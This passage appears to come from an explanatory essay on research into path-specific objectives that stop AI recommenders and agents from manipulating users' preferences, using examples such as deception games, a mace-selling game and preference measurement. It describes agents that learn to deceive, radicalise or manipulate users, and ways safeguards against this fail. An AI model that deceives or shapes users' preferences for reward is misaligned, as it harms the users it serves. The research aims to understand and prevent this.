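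The method works as intended here, but the result depends on the numbers. If the first panda link had a 55% chance of being clicked, the same agent would expect 1.16 clicks from pandas, show them and change the user's preferences without aiming to. Holtman also points out that when every available post changes people's opinions, no way of choosing between them will prevent influence.

Farquhar and colleagues themselves raise a more worrying case, in which the content that a user finds most interesting, given their present outlook, might also radicalise them. The agent would show it for the direct clicks. Whether this happens depends on stability. They say designers can disprove stability with a single example but have no established way to prove it. The brief shift in people's priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured gives some reason to doubt stability.

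### When the influence is the point

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific objectives on two small games in which one player can mislead another. In the first, a player is strong nine times out of ten and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this move, but not the player's strength, and decides whether to attack. A weak player does best by defending, because that makes it look strong. During training, the researchers removed the effect of the player's move on the opponent's decision. The player could then gain only from the move that suited its real strength, so it learned to be honest.

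In the second game, one player sees a number and sends a signal, and the other bets on what the number is. The first player earns points only through the other's bet, and occasionally earns more by misleading the other player. With the arrow cut, the first player's actions had no effect on its score, so it learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method rules out teaching, persuading and coordinating as well as deceiving.

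The same would happen to an assistant whose job is to change somebody. If a woman asks for help learning to love classical music and the designers have marked musical taste as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for succeeding. The designers could leave musical taste unmarked, but then an assistant would also be free to shape the taste of someone who never asked. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is ethically complicated.

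Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a "shield", which checks each new policy for deception during training and keeps the last one that passed if the new one fails. Training with the shield found the best honest policy in both games. However, the shield checked every possible situation, which is practical only in a tiny game, and it relied on a precise definition of deception. A shield for preferences would need an equally precise definition of unacceptable influence, and none of the proposed standards is close to providing one.

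### Predicting people who never exist

The score for flattery in the first table requires a prediction about a Ruth who has been flattered but not changed by it. Experiments can give designers the information they need to predict effects one step ahead, but generally not effects further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues explain why, using a result from causal inference.

Suppose flattery keeps Ruth at home tonight, so that she misses a friend's dinner. Missing it frees up time for the app tomorrow, which is an ordinary effect and should count. It also makes her care a little less about her friends, which is a change in the delicate state and shouldn't count. To compute the path-specific score, designers must therefore consider a hypothetical world in which Ruth has the schedule that results from missing the dinner but the tastes she would have had if she had gone. No experiment can put a real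 person in that position. Designers can calculate the score in a simulation, or estimate it using assumptions that they can't fully test.

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows what can go wrong when an agent learns the prediction from data. In its example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents. If the opponent wins with a flashy, expensive mace, the new player may decide the mace is the key to winning and buy one, although a cheap longsword is just as good. To remove the incentive to change players' preferences, the designers tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had never changed.

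But someone who loses to a mace also learns how to fight with one, so in the data, the players who rank the mace highly are the same players who know how to use it. The system has to predict what a player with the skill but the original ranking would buy, and the data include no such player. Two models therefore fit the data equally well, one in which ranking drives purchases and one in which skill does. The safeguard works if the system learns the first model, but if it learns the second, it predicts a mace sale even with the ranking held fixed and keeps matching new players with mace-wielders.

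More data may not help much, because if a few such players turn up, they will be unusual, like an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then treat everyone based on that artist's behavior.

The researchers who proposed the original redesign agreed that it still allows side effects. Armstrong replied that the problem is more dangerous than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. He seems right about agents that learn their own causal model, since Proposition 1 holds for the diagram the designers drew and the agent may have learned a different one. Developers could break up some of these correlations, for instance by letting new players practise with a mace before they lose to one. Holtman suggests also holding the player's skill fixed, but he notes that each further variable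 treated this way leaves the system less able to choose sensibly, and that picking opponents at random would be simpler in practice.

Designers also have to measure preferences. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who learns which options are good by trying them but misperceives some of the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. The option then seems to succeed 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. This user would behave exactly like someone who sees results accurately and has an option that really does succeed 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the user's choices can't do better than guessing which kind of user it is.

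They also prove that an active test can detect one kind of bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the surer they already are. The observer makes an option fail many times in a row, and only a biased user keeps choosing it. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the user believes. It would also suit a companion app poorly, because the app would have to disappoint Ruth repeatedly to find out what she wants, and might well change what she wants in the process.

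### Language models

None of these experiments trained a language model on conversations with people. The most similar project is *MONA*, which Farquhar also led. It rewards one action at a time, so the agent still has an incentive to control the next state but not later ones. Its test environments included programming and loan applications, but none had a user whose preferences could change.

In principle, developers could approximate a fixed-state default for a chatbot by having someone who hasn't taken part in a long conversation rate its later replies. The chatbot would then get no higher ratings for having changed its user's tastes. But the rater's tastes would differ from the user's, so the rater might mark down a reply that suited an interest the user had developed without the chatbot's help. Changing the rater between replies also doesn't address influence within a single reply.
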